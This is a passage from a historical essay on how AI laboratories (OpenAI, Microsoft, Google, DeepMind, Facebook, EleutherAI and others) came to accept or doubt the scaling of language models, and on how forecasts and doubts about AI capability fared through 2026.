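In August 2017, before it invested in OpenAI, Microsoft refused to provide the computing for OpenAI's Dota project. The two had worked together since 2016, when Sam Altman negotiated $50 million of donated computing over three years. Microsoft's cloud executives refused the Dota project after calculating its cost. One of them, Jason Zander, expected it to bring Microsoft's cloud some publicity but wrote that he would not "take a complete bath" to get it. OpenAI went to Google for the computing instead.

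By January 2018, Microsoft's executives were debating whether to keep working with OpenAI, according to GeekWire. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough toward general intelligence. Eric Horvitz, another senior scientist, had proposed working on AI that extends human abilities instead of beating people at games, and sensed little interest. Scott argued for continuing mainly because OpenAI was quickly gaining credibility among researchers and might criticize Microsoft if it left for Amazon.

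Eighteen months later Microsoft invested $1 billion, with an option to invest a second billion, in return for exclusive rights to provide OpenAI's cloud computing and a license to sell its technology. An email exchange of June 12, 2019, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), released in the US government's antitrust case against Google, explains much of the change. Scott writes that he was wrong to have been highly dismissive while OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain were competing at "game-playing stunts". The laboratories had since used the computing systems they built for games to train language models that Microsoft could not easily copy.

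Scott's example was Google's BERT-large, which had 340 million parameters. Google had published the design, but Microsoft still needed about six months to train its own copy because its computing systems were not good enough. Google had already had the model for at least six months before that, so it had a year to put BERT into products and move on to larger models. Google Search had just improved by 10 percentage points on one measure of question answering that Microsoft tracked. Scott concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

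Confino (2024) credits the exchange with starting Microsoft's investment in AI. But Nadella seems to have already made up his mind, because in his reply he forwarded the email to the finance chief, Amy Hood, as a good explanation of why he wanted the deal. OpenAI had also made its case in person. Luan remembers flying to Seattle with Altman and OpenAI's finance chief for a final pitch to Nadella, Scott and Hood, where he demonstrated a slightly larger version of GPT-2 that was a day or two old.

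Bill Gates disagreed with the investment in OpenAI. Nadella testified that Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI. *What the AI Insiders Knew (and When They Knew It)* (Andrews, 2026) quotes an interview in which Nadella recalled Gates telling him that he would "burn this billion dollars". Nadella said in his deposition that he and Scott went ahead because they found OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models more promising than the alternatives. Hood expected Microsoft to profit mainly from selling cloud computing if OpenAI succeeded.

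Microsoft's executives could have had these motives without believing that scale alone leads to general intelligence. The public parts of Scott's email are about catching up with Google in computing systems and products, and most of the rest is redacted. Expecting larger language models to improve search and email was reason enough to invest.

Microsoft also built its own large models. Seven months after the OpenAI deal, it published Turing-NLG along with DeepSpeed, software that spreads the training of a large model over many chips. In March 2021 it agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in OpenAI, but it did not disclose the agreement until January 2023.

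Nvidia had a clear commercial reason to favor larger models, since it sold the chips that trained them. In 2019 its engineers published Megatron-LM, a method for splitting one transformer across many GPUs, and released the code. A graduate student who had reproduced GPT-2 later said that with this code and enough money, a high school student could train such a model. AI21 Labs and EleutherAI both used the code. In October 2021 Nvidia and Microsoft combined their tools to train Megatron-Turing NLG, the largest dense model published by the end of that year.

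### Google Brain

Google researchers had invented the transformer, and one of them, Noam Shazeer, was as committed to scale as anyone at OpenAI. He and his colleagues had published a mixture-of-experts model with up to 137 billion parameters in January 2017. Luan recalls that Shazeer was already giving talks about wanting a trillion parameters. While OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3, Luan woke every day worried that Shazeer would finish first.

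Google was also willing to devote a lot of computing power to a language model. Epoch AI's database puts the training compute of Meena, a Google chatbot, at about 1.1 × 10^23 operations, a third of what GPT-3 used. Meena had only 2.6 billion parameters, and Google trained it on the same 40 billion words of online conversation more than a hundred times. At six operations per parameter per token, the same compute could have trained a model of about 60 billion parameters on as much text as GPT-3 was trained on. Google published Meena in January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI published its scaling laws the same month and recommended the opposite approach, training a very large model for a relatively short time.

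So Branwen's charge is too broad. Some people at Google Brain believed in scale, and one project had a budget within reach of GPT-3's, but the organization did not combine the two. Luan blames the way it allocated computing power. Each researcher used credits to buy time on Google's chips at a price set by supply and demand, so anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own work. Luan thinks research leaders should have noticed which ideas were working, moved resources to them and closed down others. He thinks Google would have "destroyed" OpenAI if they had given Shazeer half of its AI chips.

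Luan's account is first-hand, since he worked at both companies, but he had reasons to tell it this way. He had helped create OpenAI's focused way of working, so the account reflects well on his own decisions, and he had since founded an AI company that competed with Google. He joined Google only after leaving OpenAI, so he did not see from inside how Google allocated chips in 2019. Meena shows that at least one Google team did get a very large allocation.

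Google Brain also pursued scale through mixture-of-experts models, which leave most of their parameters unused for any given token. GShard, a translation system published a month after GPT-3, had 600 billion parameters, and the Switch Transformer passed 1.6 trillion the following January. Branwen did not count these as bets on scale, comparing such a model to a few hundred shallow models glued together, which would probably not learn the same interesting things as a dense model. In Branwen's view, Google Brain was too practical to gamble on anything more speculative and built GShard because it might improve Google Translate.

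The distinction is a fair warning about parameter counts, but it is weaker evidence of what researchers believed. Researchers who try to get more parameters for each unit of compute think size matters, even if they have chosen a less successful way to increase it. In 2019, Google's T5 paper had also named model size as a key component of progress.

#### The chatbots Google kept to itself

Fear for its reputation may also explain Google's apparent lack of interest. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* describes how Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, began the chatbot Meena as a side project. Shazeer joined later, and the team gave it more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. According to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*, Shazeer predicted in a memo that Meena could replace Google's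 search engine and earn trillions of dollars.

The team asked to release Meena, at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leaders refused because they thought Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. De Freitas and Shazeer also tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. The Assistant team experimented with it, but executives would not allow a public demonstration. In Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, Gaurav Nemade, the chatbot's first product manager, cites public relations as a main reason. Staff remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had withdrawn in 2016 after users got it to praise Hitler.

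Google had more to lose than OpenAI from an embarrassing chatbot, because most of its revenue came from ads beside search results that people trusted. It was also in a public dispute with Timnit Gebru over her paper on the dangers of language models. In May 2021 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented LaMDA at the company's annual conference, but showed only two recorded conversations, in which it played the planet Pluto and a paper airplane. De Freitas and Shazeer left late that year to start their own company, although Pichai had asked them to stay. A Google spokesman later said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product safe enough for daily use.

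Google trained no dense model of GPT-3's size in 2020, and caution about releasing models was probably an indirect reason. Caution alone does not explain the decision, because Google could have trained such a model and kept it private, as it did with LaMDA. But a team that expects its managers to block a product has a harder time convincing colleagues to give up their chips for it.

### DeepMind

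DeepMind showed with AlphaGo Zero in 2017 that it would pay for very large training runs, though this one was for a program that played a board game. Its best-known projects were agents, programs that act in an environment such as a game and learn from rewards. This work and DeepMind's interest in neuroscience as a source of ideas both fitted the weak scaling hypothesis, which Branwen attributed to the company. When a design for a hard problem proved scalable, as AlphaZero did for board games and AlphaStar did for the strategy game StarCraft II, DeepMind was happy to enlarge it. Otherwise it made small improvements on standard sets of games. Because Google funded it, DeepMind never had to stake everything on one idea.

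That is a fair description of its published work up to 2020. But Branwen also asked whether DeepMind or Google Brain might be secretly building a successor to GPT-3, and judged that they were not. On October 26, 2020, Branwen noted that no rival had come close to GPT-3. DeepMind trained Gopher that November and December, using nearly twice GPT-3's compute.

The timing comes from Ben Cottier, who studied the spread of such models for the think tank Rethink Priorities in 2022. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that colleagues began scaling up language models soon after he arrived. They wanted models that could communicate with people, for research on keeping AI systems under human direction. GPT-3 then "did add an organizational push". On this evidence, some people at DeepMind believed in scaling before GPT-3, and the organization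 as a whole came to believe in it within a few months afterward.

DeepMind published Gopher in December 2021, a year after training it. OpenAI had also held back GPT-3, for about four months by Cottier's rough estimate. With delays this long, a lack of published models is poor evidence of what a laboratory is doing. Branwen later acknowledged in a comment that both Google laboratories had moved enormously toward scaling since May 2020, DeepMind fairly quickly and Google Brain perhaps more slowly.

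### Facebook

Facebook's AI leaders had publicly doubted scaling. Jérôme Pesenti thought the cost of top experiments could not keep rising, and Yann LeCun did not expect larger text models to lead to general intelligence. In 2020, Branwen dismissed the company's laboratory as irrelevant and uninterested.

Facebook's researchers were not uniformly skeptical of scale. In April 2020 they published Blender, a chatbot with 9.4 billion parameters, and let others download it, while Google had not released Meena. Facebook also kept buying large amounts of hardware. Branwen later admitted to being puzzled by the company, since its most interesting research, on learning from unlabeled audio and video, depended heavily on scale. Branwen guessed that LeCun's views discouraged researchers from proposing projects whose stated purpose was scaling, but no evidence from inside the company supports this. By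 the end of 2021, Facebook had still not published a dense language model of GPT-3's size.

### What the largest companies could afford

In July 2020 Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher, argued in *Are we in an AI overhang?* that big technology companies could immediately pay for far larger models. He defined an overhang as a period in which people could already build a transformative AI system but have not, because nobody has realized that it is possible. When someone tries, the system is much more capable than anyone expected.

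Jones thought GPT-3 had revealed such a period. He considered it the first AI system with obvious and immediate economic value, and the estimated $5 million for its training compute was insignificant to a company like Google or Facebook. He expected it to prompt projects 100 times larger within months. At GPT-3's prices, such a project would cost about $500 million, or 2.5% of the $20 billion that Ryan Carey had given as a year's research budget at Amazon or Google. Pesenti, by contrast, had said that nobody could afford an experiment costing nine figures.

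Readers raised several objections:

- OpenAI's own scaling laws implied that its recipe would run short of data at less than three times GPT-3's compute.
- Connecting 500,000 chips is a much harder engineering problem than connecting 500.
- It was not obvious what Google would use such a model for, or that anyone there with the authority to spend the money believed in a market for it.

Jones had shown that the companies could pay, but not that their executives would want to. Nine months later he called his post "shrill" and wrote that reality had "substantially undershot" his fears. He thought he had been wrong to treat his own reaction to GPT-3 as typical. He knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it, even among people who had worried about AI for years. He still believed that companies could run vastly larger projects, but persuading the people who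 controlled the budgets was much harder than he had expected.

By the end of 2021 nobody had published a model that used even 10 times GPT-3's compute. Megatron-Turing NLG, which had three times the parameters and was trained on slightly less text, used roughly three times as much. This supports Branwen to some extent, because money was available and companies chose not to spend it. But it also shows how cautious organizations remained even after accepting the case for scale. Microsoft, Nvidia and DeepMind all built models larger than GPT-3, but none came close to a hundredfold increase in compute.

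### Anthropic and EleutherAI

OpenAI lost some of its firmest believers in scale in December 2020, when Dario Amodei left with his sister Daniela and a group of senior researchers. They founded Anthropic early in 2021. Andrews argues that Amodei left because scaling was working and he thought it irresponsible to deploy the results without better safeguards. The new company raised $124 million in its first funding round, about 25 times the estimated compute cost of training GPT-3. It had no product, and private investors backed it largely because of its founders' record with GPT-3. Within a year it had a model with 52 billion parameters, which it used for research on making assistants helpful and honest.

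EleutherAI is a useful comparison with Google because it believed in scaling but lacked the computing power to pursue it. Its volunteers came together online in 2020 to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. They first trained models on chips that Google lent to researchers for free, but these were not nearly enough to train a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. CoreWeave, a young cloud company, then offered them free use of its GPUs. In return, the volunteers tested the hardware and showed CoreWeave what its future customers would need to train large models.

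Limited budgets and a shortage of chips kept CoreWeave from supplying EleutherAI with enough computing power to reproduce GPT-3. The largest model EleutherAI released by the end of 2021, GPT-J, had 6 billion parameters, and one with 20 billion followed in February 2022. Sid Black, a leading contributor, told Cottier there was a 40 to 50% chance that the group had the skills to reproduce GPT-3 and lacked only computing power. Cottier thought that was probably too confident, since a group that has never attempted a training run of that size cannot know what would go wrong. The cost of computing still kept almost everyone outside large companies and well-funded startups from producing a model like GPT-3, even if they believed in scaling.

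### China, South Korea and Israel

Many of the first organizations to match GPT-3's size were outside the United States and Britain. Naver, South Korea's leading search company, announced HyperCLOVA in May 2021. Cottier counts it as the first publicly known model after GPT-3 with broadly similar abilities. AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup, followed in August with Jurassic-1 Jumbo, which had 3 billion more parameters than GPT-3 and a larger token vocabulary.

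Neither was an exact copy. A laboratory gains more from a model that differs in a useful way, because researchers want to publish something new and companies want something to sell. HyperCLOVA, for example, was designed for Korean, which made up only a tiny part of GPT-3's training text.

In China, state-backed institutes shared the cost. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen worked with Huawei on PanGu-α and with Baidu on ERNIE 3.0 Titan, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence produced Wu Dao 2.0. PanGu-α had 200 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3, but its developers trained it on too little text for its size. Cottier judged that it fell short of its potential, so its parameter count is a poor guide to how it compared with GPT-3. The developers may have run out of time or money, or met a technical problem they could not solve.

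In 2020, Branwen was unsure about China. Its companies seemed more interested in general intelligence than most Western ones, but Branwen suspected that easy money from surveillance and online shopping was drawing talent away from other work. Chinese organizations built three of the nine large dense models of 2021. Baidu published ERNIE 3.0 Titan four years after publishing its own scaling curves, and only after OpenAI had shown what a model of this size could do.

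### How GPT-3 changed other laboratories' plans

Cottier tried to estimate how much GPT-3 had sped up other developers' work. He surveyed models published up to September 2022 and found 13 similar to GPT-3 in design and performance. He examined nine language models in depth, compiled a database of their costs, team sizes and training details, and questioned people who had worked on such models.

Cottier judged how surprising GPT-3 was by estimating when people would have expected a model with that much training compute, based on what they knew just before GPT-3 appeared.

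| Evidence | Expected arrival after May 2020 | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average trend in training compute | 25 months | 30% |
| Upper range of the trend for language models | 2 months | 50% |
| Opinion of one researcher who had trained large models | 12 months | 20% |

The weighted average is 25 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.5 + 12 × 0.2, or about 11 months. Cottier gave a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. He attributed most of the surprise to OpenAI's willingness to pay for the compute and solve the engineering problems.

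He then estimated how long another organization would have taken to discover the scaling laws or build a model with GPT-3's abilities if OpenAI had published neither. His estimate was about six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He chose a figure below 11 months partly because the trend did not fully capture the growing interest in pretrained language models since 2018. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, had also told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not surprising. She thought that someone else would inevitably have reached the same scale and that Google clearly had the resources, but she did not know whether Google would have made it a priority.

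The estimate depends heavily on judgment. The three figures in the table range from 2 to 25 months, and giving them equal weight would raise the average to 13 months. Cottier widened the final interval because he knew almost nothing about Google's and DeepMind's plans at the time.

Cottier's findings on cost also qualify Branwen's account of GPT-3 as a cheap experiment that rivals were too timid to try. He estimated that the final training run cost $12 million, more than twice the usual estimate, and that all the compute, including preliminary experiments and failed attempts, cost $49 million (90% interval: $15 million to $130 million). Google could easily have afforded this, but it is a much larger sum to request for an idea that might fail. Across the projects he studied, compute made up an estimated 87% of the combined cost of compute and salaries. After the cost of compute, the most serious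 obstacle was finding engineers who could keep a training run stable across many chips.

Publicity helped overcome these obstacles. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2% of their eventual peak for six weeks after the paper appeared, then rose sharply in mid-July 2020 as users' demonstrations spread. Cottier concluded that the attention a result receives matters as much as its publication. He thought OpenAI had been paying the most attention to scaling, DeepMind less and Google less still. His view is a milder version of Branwen's claim about conviction. It fits the evidence better because it allows for people at DeepMind and Google who already believed in larger models but could not yet commit their employers to building them.

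DeepMind finished training Gopher seven months after the GPT-3 paper. If the paper sped up that work by six months, then without it DeepMind would have finished around the middle of 2021, about a year after OpenAI published GPT-3.

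## How the doubts and forecasts fared, 2021 to 2026

By the end of 2021 several laboratories had matched GPT-3's size, but few people had written down how much they expected such models to improve. Written forecasts test doubts better than recollections do, because later events change how people remember their old opinions.

### Forecasts for two hard tests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores AI systems would reach on four tests over the next four years. His research group had helped build two of the tests, MATH and MMLU. MATH has 12,500 problems from high school mathematics competitions, and the system must produce each answer itself. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high school to postgraduate level. Steinhardt compared the first forecasts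 with the results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) and added a second year in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023).

| Test | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual, June 2022 | Actual, June 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 68% | 86.4% |

The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly optimistic, and at least one person had told the group that the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a 2026 forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record. Google's June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

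Google published the 50.3% result on the day the forecasts came due. If it had waited a day, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. The accuracy of a one-year forecast can depend this heavily on a single paper, but the size of the jump would have been a surprise on any date. By contrast, the forecasters overestimated how quickly image classifiers would get better at resisting deliberately altered pictures.

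*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) found that accuracy on MATH rose very slowly with model size. It estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to score 40% if the trend continued, and concluded that progress would require better algorithms as well as scale. Google's Minerva later scored 50.3% with 540 billion (5.4 × 10^11) parameters.

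Minerva was built from PaLM, a general language model that Google had described two months earlier. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz et al., 2022) reported MATH scores that show how much each change from PaLM contributed.

| MATH score (%) | 8 billion parameters | 62 billion | 540 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM | 1.5 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| Minerva, one attempt | 14.1 | 27.6 | 33.6 |
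| Minerva, most common answer from many attempts | 25.4 | 43.4 | 50.3 |

Making PaLM 68 times larger raised its score by only 7 points. Further training on mathematical text, which produced the Minerva models, added 25 points at the largest size, and taking the model's most common answer over many attempts added another 17. The smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that size alone would do little at any scale then affordable. But people who inferred that progress would be slow were wrong, because the other methods arrived within a year and worked better on larger models.

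In July 2022, a few weeks after Minerva's result, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, which turned out slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU. He attributes the 2023 gain on MMLU mainly to scale, since GPT-4 set the record with an ordinary few-shot prompt. He credits scale with only part of the 18-point gain in accuracy on MATH and suspects that training on step-by-step solutions contributed much of the rest. MMLU scores have since come close to their maximum. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

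### What researchers believed in 2022

In May and June 2022, Michael and colleagues surveyed language researchers for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* Their main results cover 327 people who had recently published at least two papers in the field's leading venues. Only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques, using resources that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in language processing. On average, respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree.

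The statement is close to the strong scaling hypothesis, though limited to language, and a researcher could reject it while still expecting larger models to be far better. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step toward general intelligence. Researchers thought the strong view was much more popular than it was, predicting 47% agreement when only 17% agreed. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (Branwen, 2022) likewise describes scaling as a minority position whose opponents were convinced that they were the powerless minority.

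Branwen also made predictions for the next two years and later annotated them. Several came true. Video and music generation improved greatly, and no laboratory published a dense model larger than PaLM, since Chinchilla had shown that existing models needed more text. Branwen calls the most important miss the prediction that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let people use their models directly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its popularity pushed Google and others to release chatbots too.

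In the annotations, Branwen also admits smaller misses. Larger image models have not been shown to resist altered pictures without special measures, and designs without attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another, remained "distinctly inferior". He did not annotate his prediction that self-driving cars would make no major progress, although by June 2024 anyone in San Francisco could hail a driverless Waymo. He gave few probabilities, so the list as a whole is hard to score.

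### Whether lower loss brought new abilities

The GPT-3 results had left open whether tasks on which scores stayed flat as models grew were unsuited to language models or just needed larger ones. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) collected cases in which larger models succeeded. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

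GPT-3 had done no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and OpenAI suspected that reading text in only one direction was part of the cause. PaLM also read in one direction, but Google trained it with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, and it scored above chance.

Some sudden jumps are an effect of the scoring, as *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of earning credit is p^10.

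| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column rises steadily, while the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. When they rescored GPT-3-style models' arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the improvement was smooth.

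This weakens the idea that abilities appear suddenly, but a sum with most of its digits right is of little use to someone who needs the correct answer. It also doesn't explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) found that scores on some tasks stayed at chance until loss fell below a threshold, then improved, even on smoother measures.

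Forecasts of task scores improved somewhat. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI said it had predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, but that some other abilities remained hard to predict. Some abilities were still hard to predict in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits on how low laboratories should let loss fall. He expected transformative abilities to emerge if loss fell further, but wrote that he did not know what they would be (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026).

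Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not account for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that follows pretraining. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Faisal (2026) reports the figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

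| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no difference in loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, a larger model without this reasoning training, also beat GPT-4o by 10 points, so lower loss did bring more ability. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates roughly the least it can do, and that later training can take it much further.

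In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models to estimate how much of recent progress came from better text prediction. At a fixed prediction loss, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year overall for the best open models. About half of the progress therefore came from something other than better text prediction, though the 95% interval is wide (35% to 75%) and the leading laboratories' closed models may differ.

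### What was added to scale

The first large gain from further training came in early 2022. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 people to write good responses and rank responses generated by models. They trained versions of GPT-3 to produce responses that people would rank highly. People preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. For the largest model, this training took about 65 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of GPT-3's pretraining compute.

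The result supports nostalgebraist's suspicion that few-shot prompting hid much of what GPT-3 could do. It also bears out the expectation in the GPT-3 paper that pure prediction would need to be supplemented with human judgments.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reported another inexpensive gain that depended on model size. Wei and colleagues gave models examples with worked solutions instead of just answers. PaLM's score on a set of school arithmetic problems rose from 18% to 57%. Models with fewer than about 100 billion parameters gained little or did worse, so a laboratory that worked only with small models would have concluded that the method was useless.

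Better data allowed small models to do more. In *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), Gunasekar and colleagues at Microsoft trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on carefully filtered code and synthetic textbooks, and it solved 50.6% of a standard set of programming problems. But GPT-3.5 had written the textbooks, so the small model benefited indirectly from a large one.

According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, better software cuts the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a sixth each year. Sam McCandlish led the 2020 scaling paper with Kaplan and also moved to Anthropic. In December 2026 he disclosed that most of that year's Claude models had each used less than 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic publishes its loss curve in a rare disclosure, revealing three generations of powerful internal models").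 That limit is about 320 times GPT-3's compute, but only a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4 a year earlier. Some of these Claude models were among the most capable in the world.

### The reported slowdown of late 2024

In November 2024, news reports suggested that larger pretraining runs were no longer bringing much improvement. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to co-found the company Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that laboratories were running short of good text. The journalist Garrison Lovely, discussing these reports in The Obsolete Newsletter, pointed out that Sutskever's company had much less money than its competitors, which gave Sutskever a reason to promote the view that pretraining had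 plateaued.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The loss figures OpenAI published in 2026 partly support the reports. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training. GPT-4.5 was the exception. Loss fell rapidly from GPT-5.3 onward, which shows that it had not reached its floor.

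The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was partly an artifact, because OpenAI measured loss on code and trained its recent models on more code. Ivanov got similar results with code and web text, though he tested only open models.

Overall progress sped up during the supposed slowdown. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best capability score grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. People who thought progress had hit a wall were right that one source of improvement had weakened, but they missed another that was replacing it. In late 2026, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the acceleration came first at OpenAI and only in late 2025 at Anthropic, and suspects that reinforcement learning on reasoning explains both.

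The Chinese company DeepSeek clearly demonstrated this method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It rewarded a pretrained model for correct answers to problems that a program could check. The model's average score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% without any increase in size.

A strong pretrained model still mattered. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0% after DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning, but 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it to imitate a larger model's solutions. This fits the view in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a great deal of data.

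Larger pretraining runs achieved little on some tasks, such as François Chollet's ARC puzzles. By Chollet's account, GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4o, four years later, scored about 5%. In December 2024 a version of o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computation per puzzle. OpenAI had trained it on public ARC puzzles, but the scores came from puzzles that were not in the training data. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough. His doubt had been sound for models that only predict text, and high scores on the test required a new kind of training.

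Tools have also extended what models can do. A reader of Steinhardt's 2023 post noted that GPT-4 had reached 84.3% on MATH when it could write and run programs, compared with the record of 69.6% under rules that excluded calculators. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and a harness, the software around the model, lets it apply that knowledge.

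### What AI could do by December 2026

In 2019 Scott Alexander had imagined a text predictor with near-infinite resources proving a famous mathematical conjecture. By the end of 2026, AI had settled several with finite ones. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. By July, a counterexample that people found with Anthropic's Fable model had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra about when polynomial maps can be reversed, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao explained it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. In December, Anthropic's Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operations on infinite-dimensional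 spaces, with a counterexample that proof-checking software confirmed. Matemáticas y sus fronteras described it in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

AI agents could also do a good deal of paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

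These results refute nost's 2021 prediction that future models would be useful for routine writing but no more intelligent than GPT-3 in any important way. They also count against Marcus's argument that neural networks interpolate between familiar examples and cannot go beyond them, because a training set cannot contain the solution to an unsolved problem. A critic could say that the systems recombined known methods, but human mathematicians do this too.

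### The doubts that remain

Scaling alone did not produce these results, and most researchers reject the strong scaling hypothesis's claim that scaling alone is enough. In a survey of 475 respondents published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in early 2025, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence. The survey came before the mathematical results of 2026, and it is unclear whether respondents counted reinforcement learning on reasoning, which had been public for only months, as a current approach.

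Sutskever, once among the firmest believers in scaling, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, mainly because models generalize much worse than people. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. The mathematical results show that models are very good at problems with a clear goal, but not that they learn a new job as quickly as a person does. The objection Brooks and Chollet raised in 2019 about inefficient learning therefore still stands.

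Advocates of scaling often cite Richard Sutton's essay, but he doesn't think language models follow its lesson. He told Patel in September 2025 that they learn to imitate people and have no real goal in the world, and that systems that learn from their own experience would overtake them. Reinforcement learning on reasoning is somewhat closer to what Sutton wants, because the model learns from whether its own attempts succeed. But he wants systems to keep learning this way throughout their lives, and developers usually stop adjusting a model's parameters before people use it.

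Yann LeCun left Meta, formerly Facebook, at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds "world models", which learn to predict what happens in physical surroundings. He still regarded language models as the wrong route to human-level intelligence. AI's achievements in mathematics and programming don't settle this, because his objection is mainly about understanding the physical world. It has become less plausible that language models are limited to modest abilities, but LeCun never specified how capable they could become.

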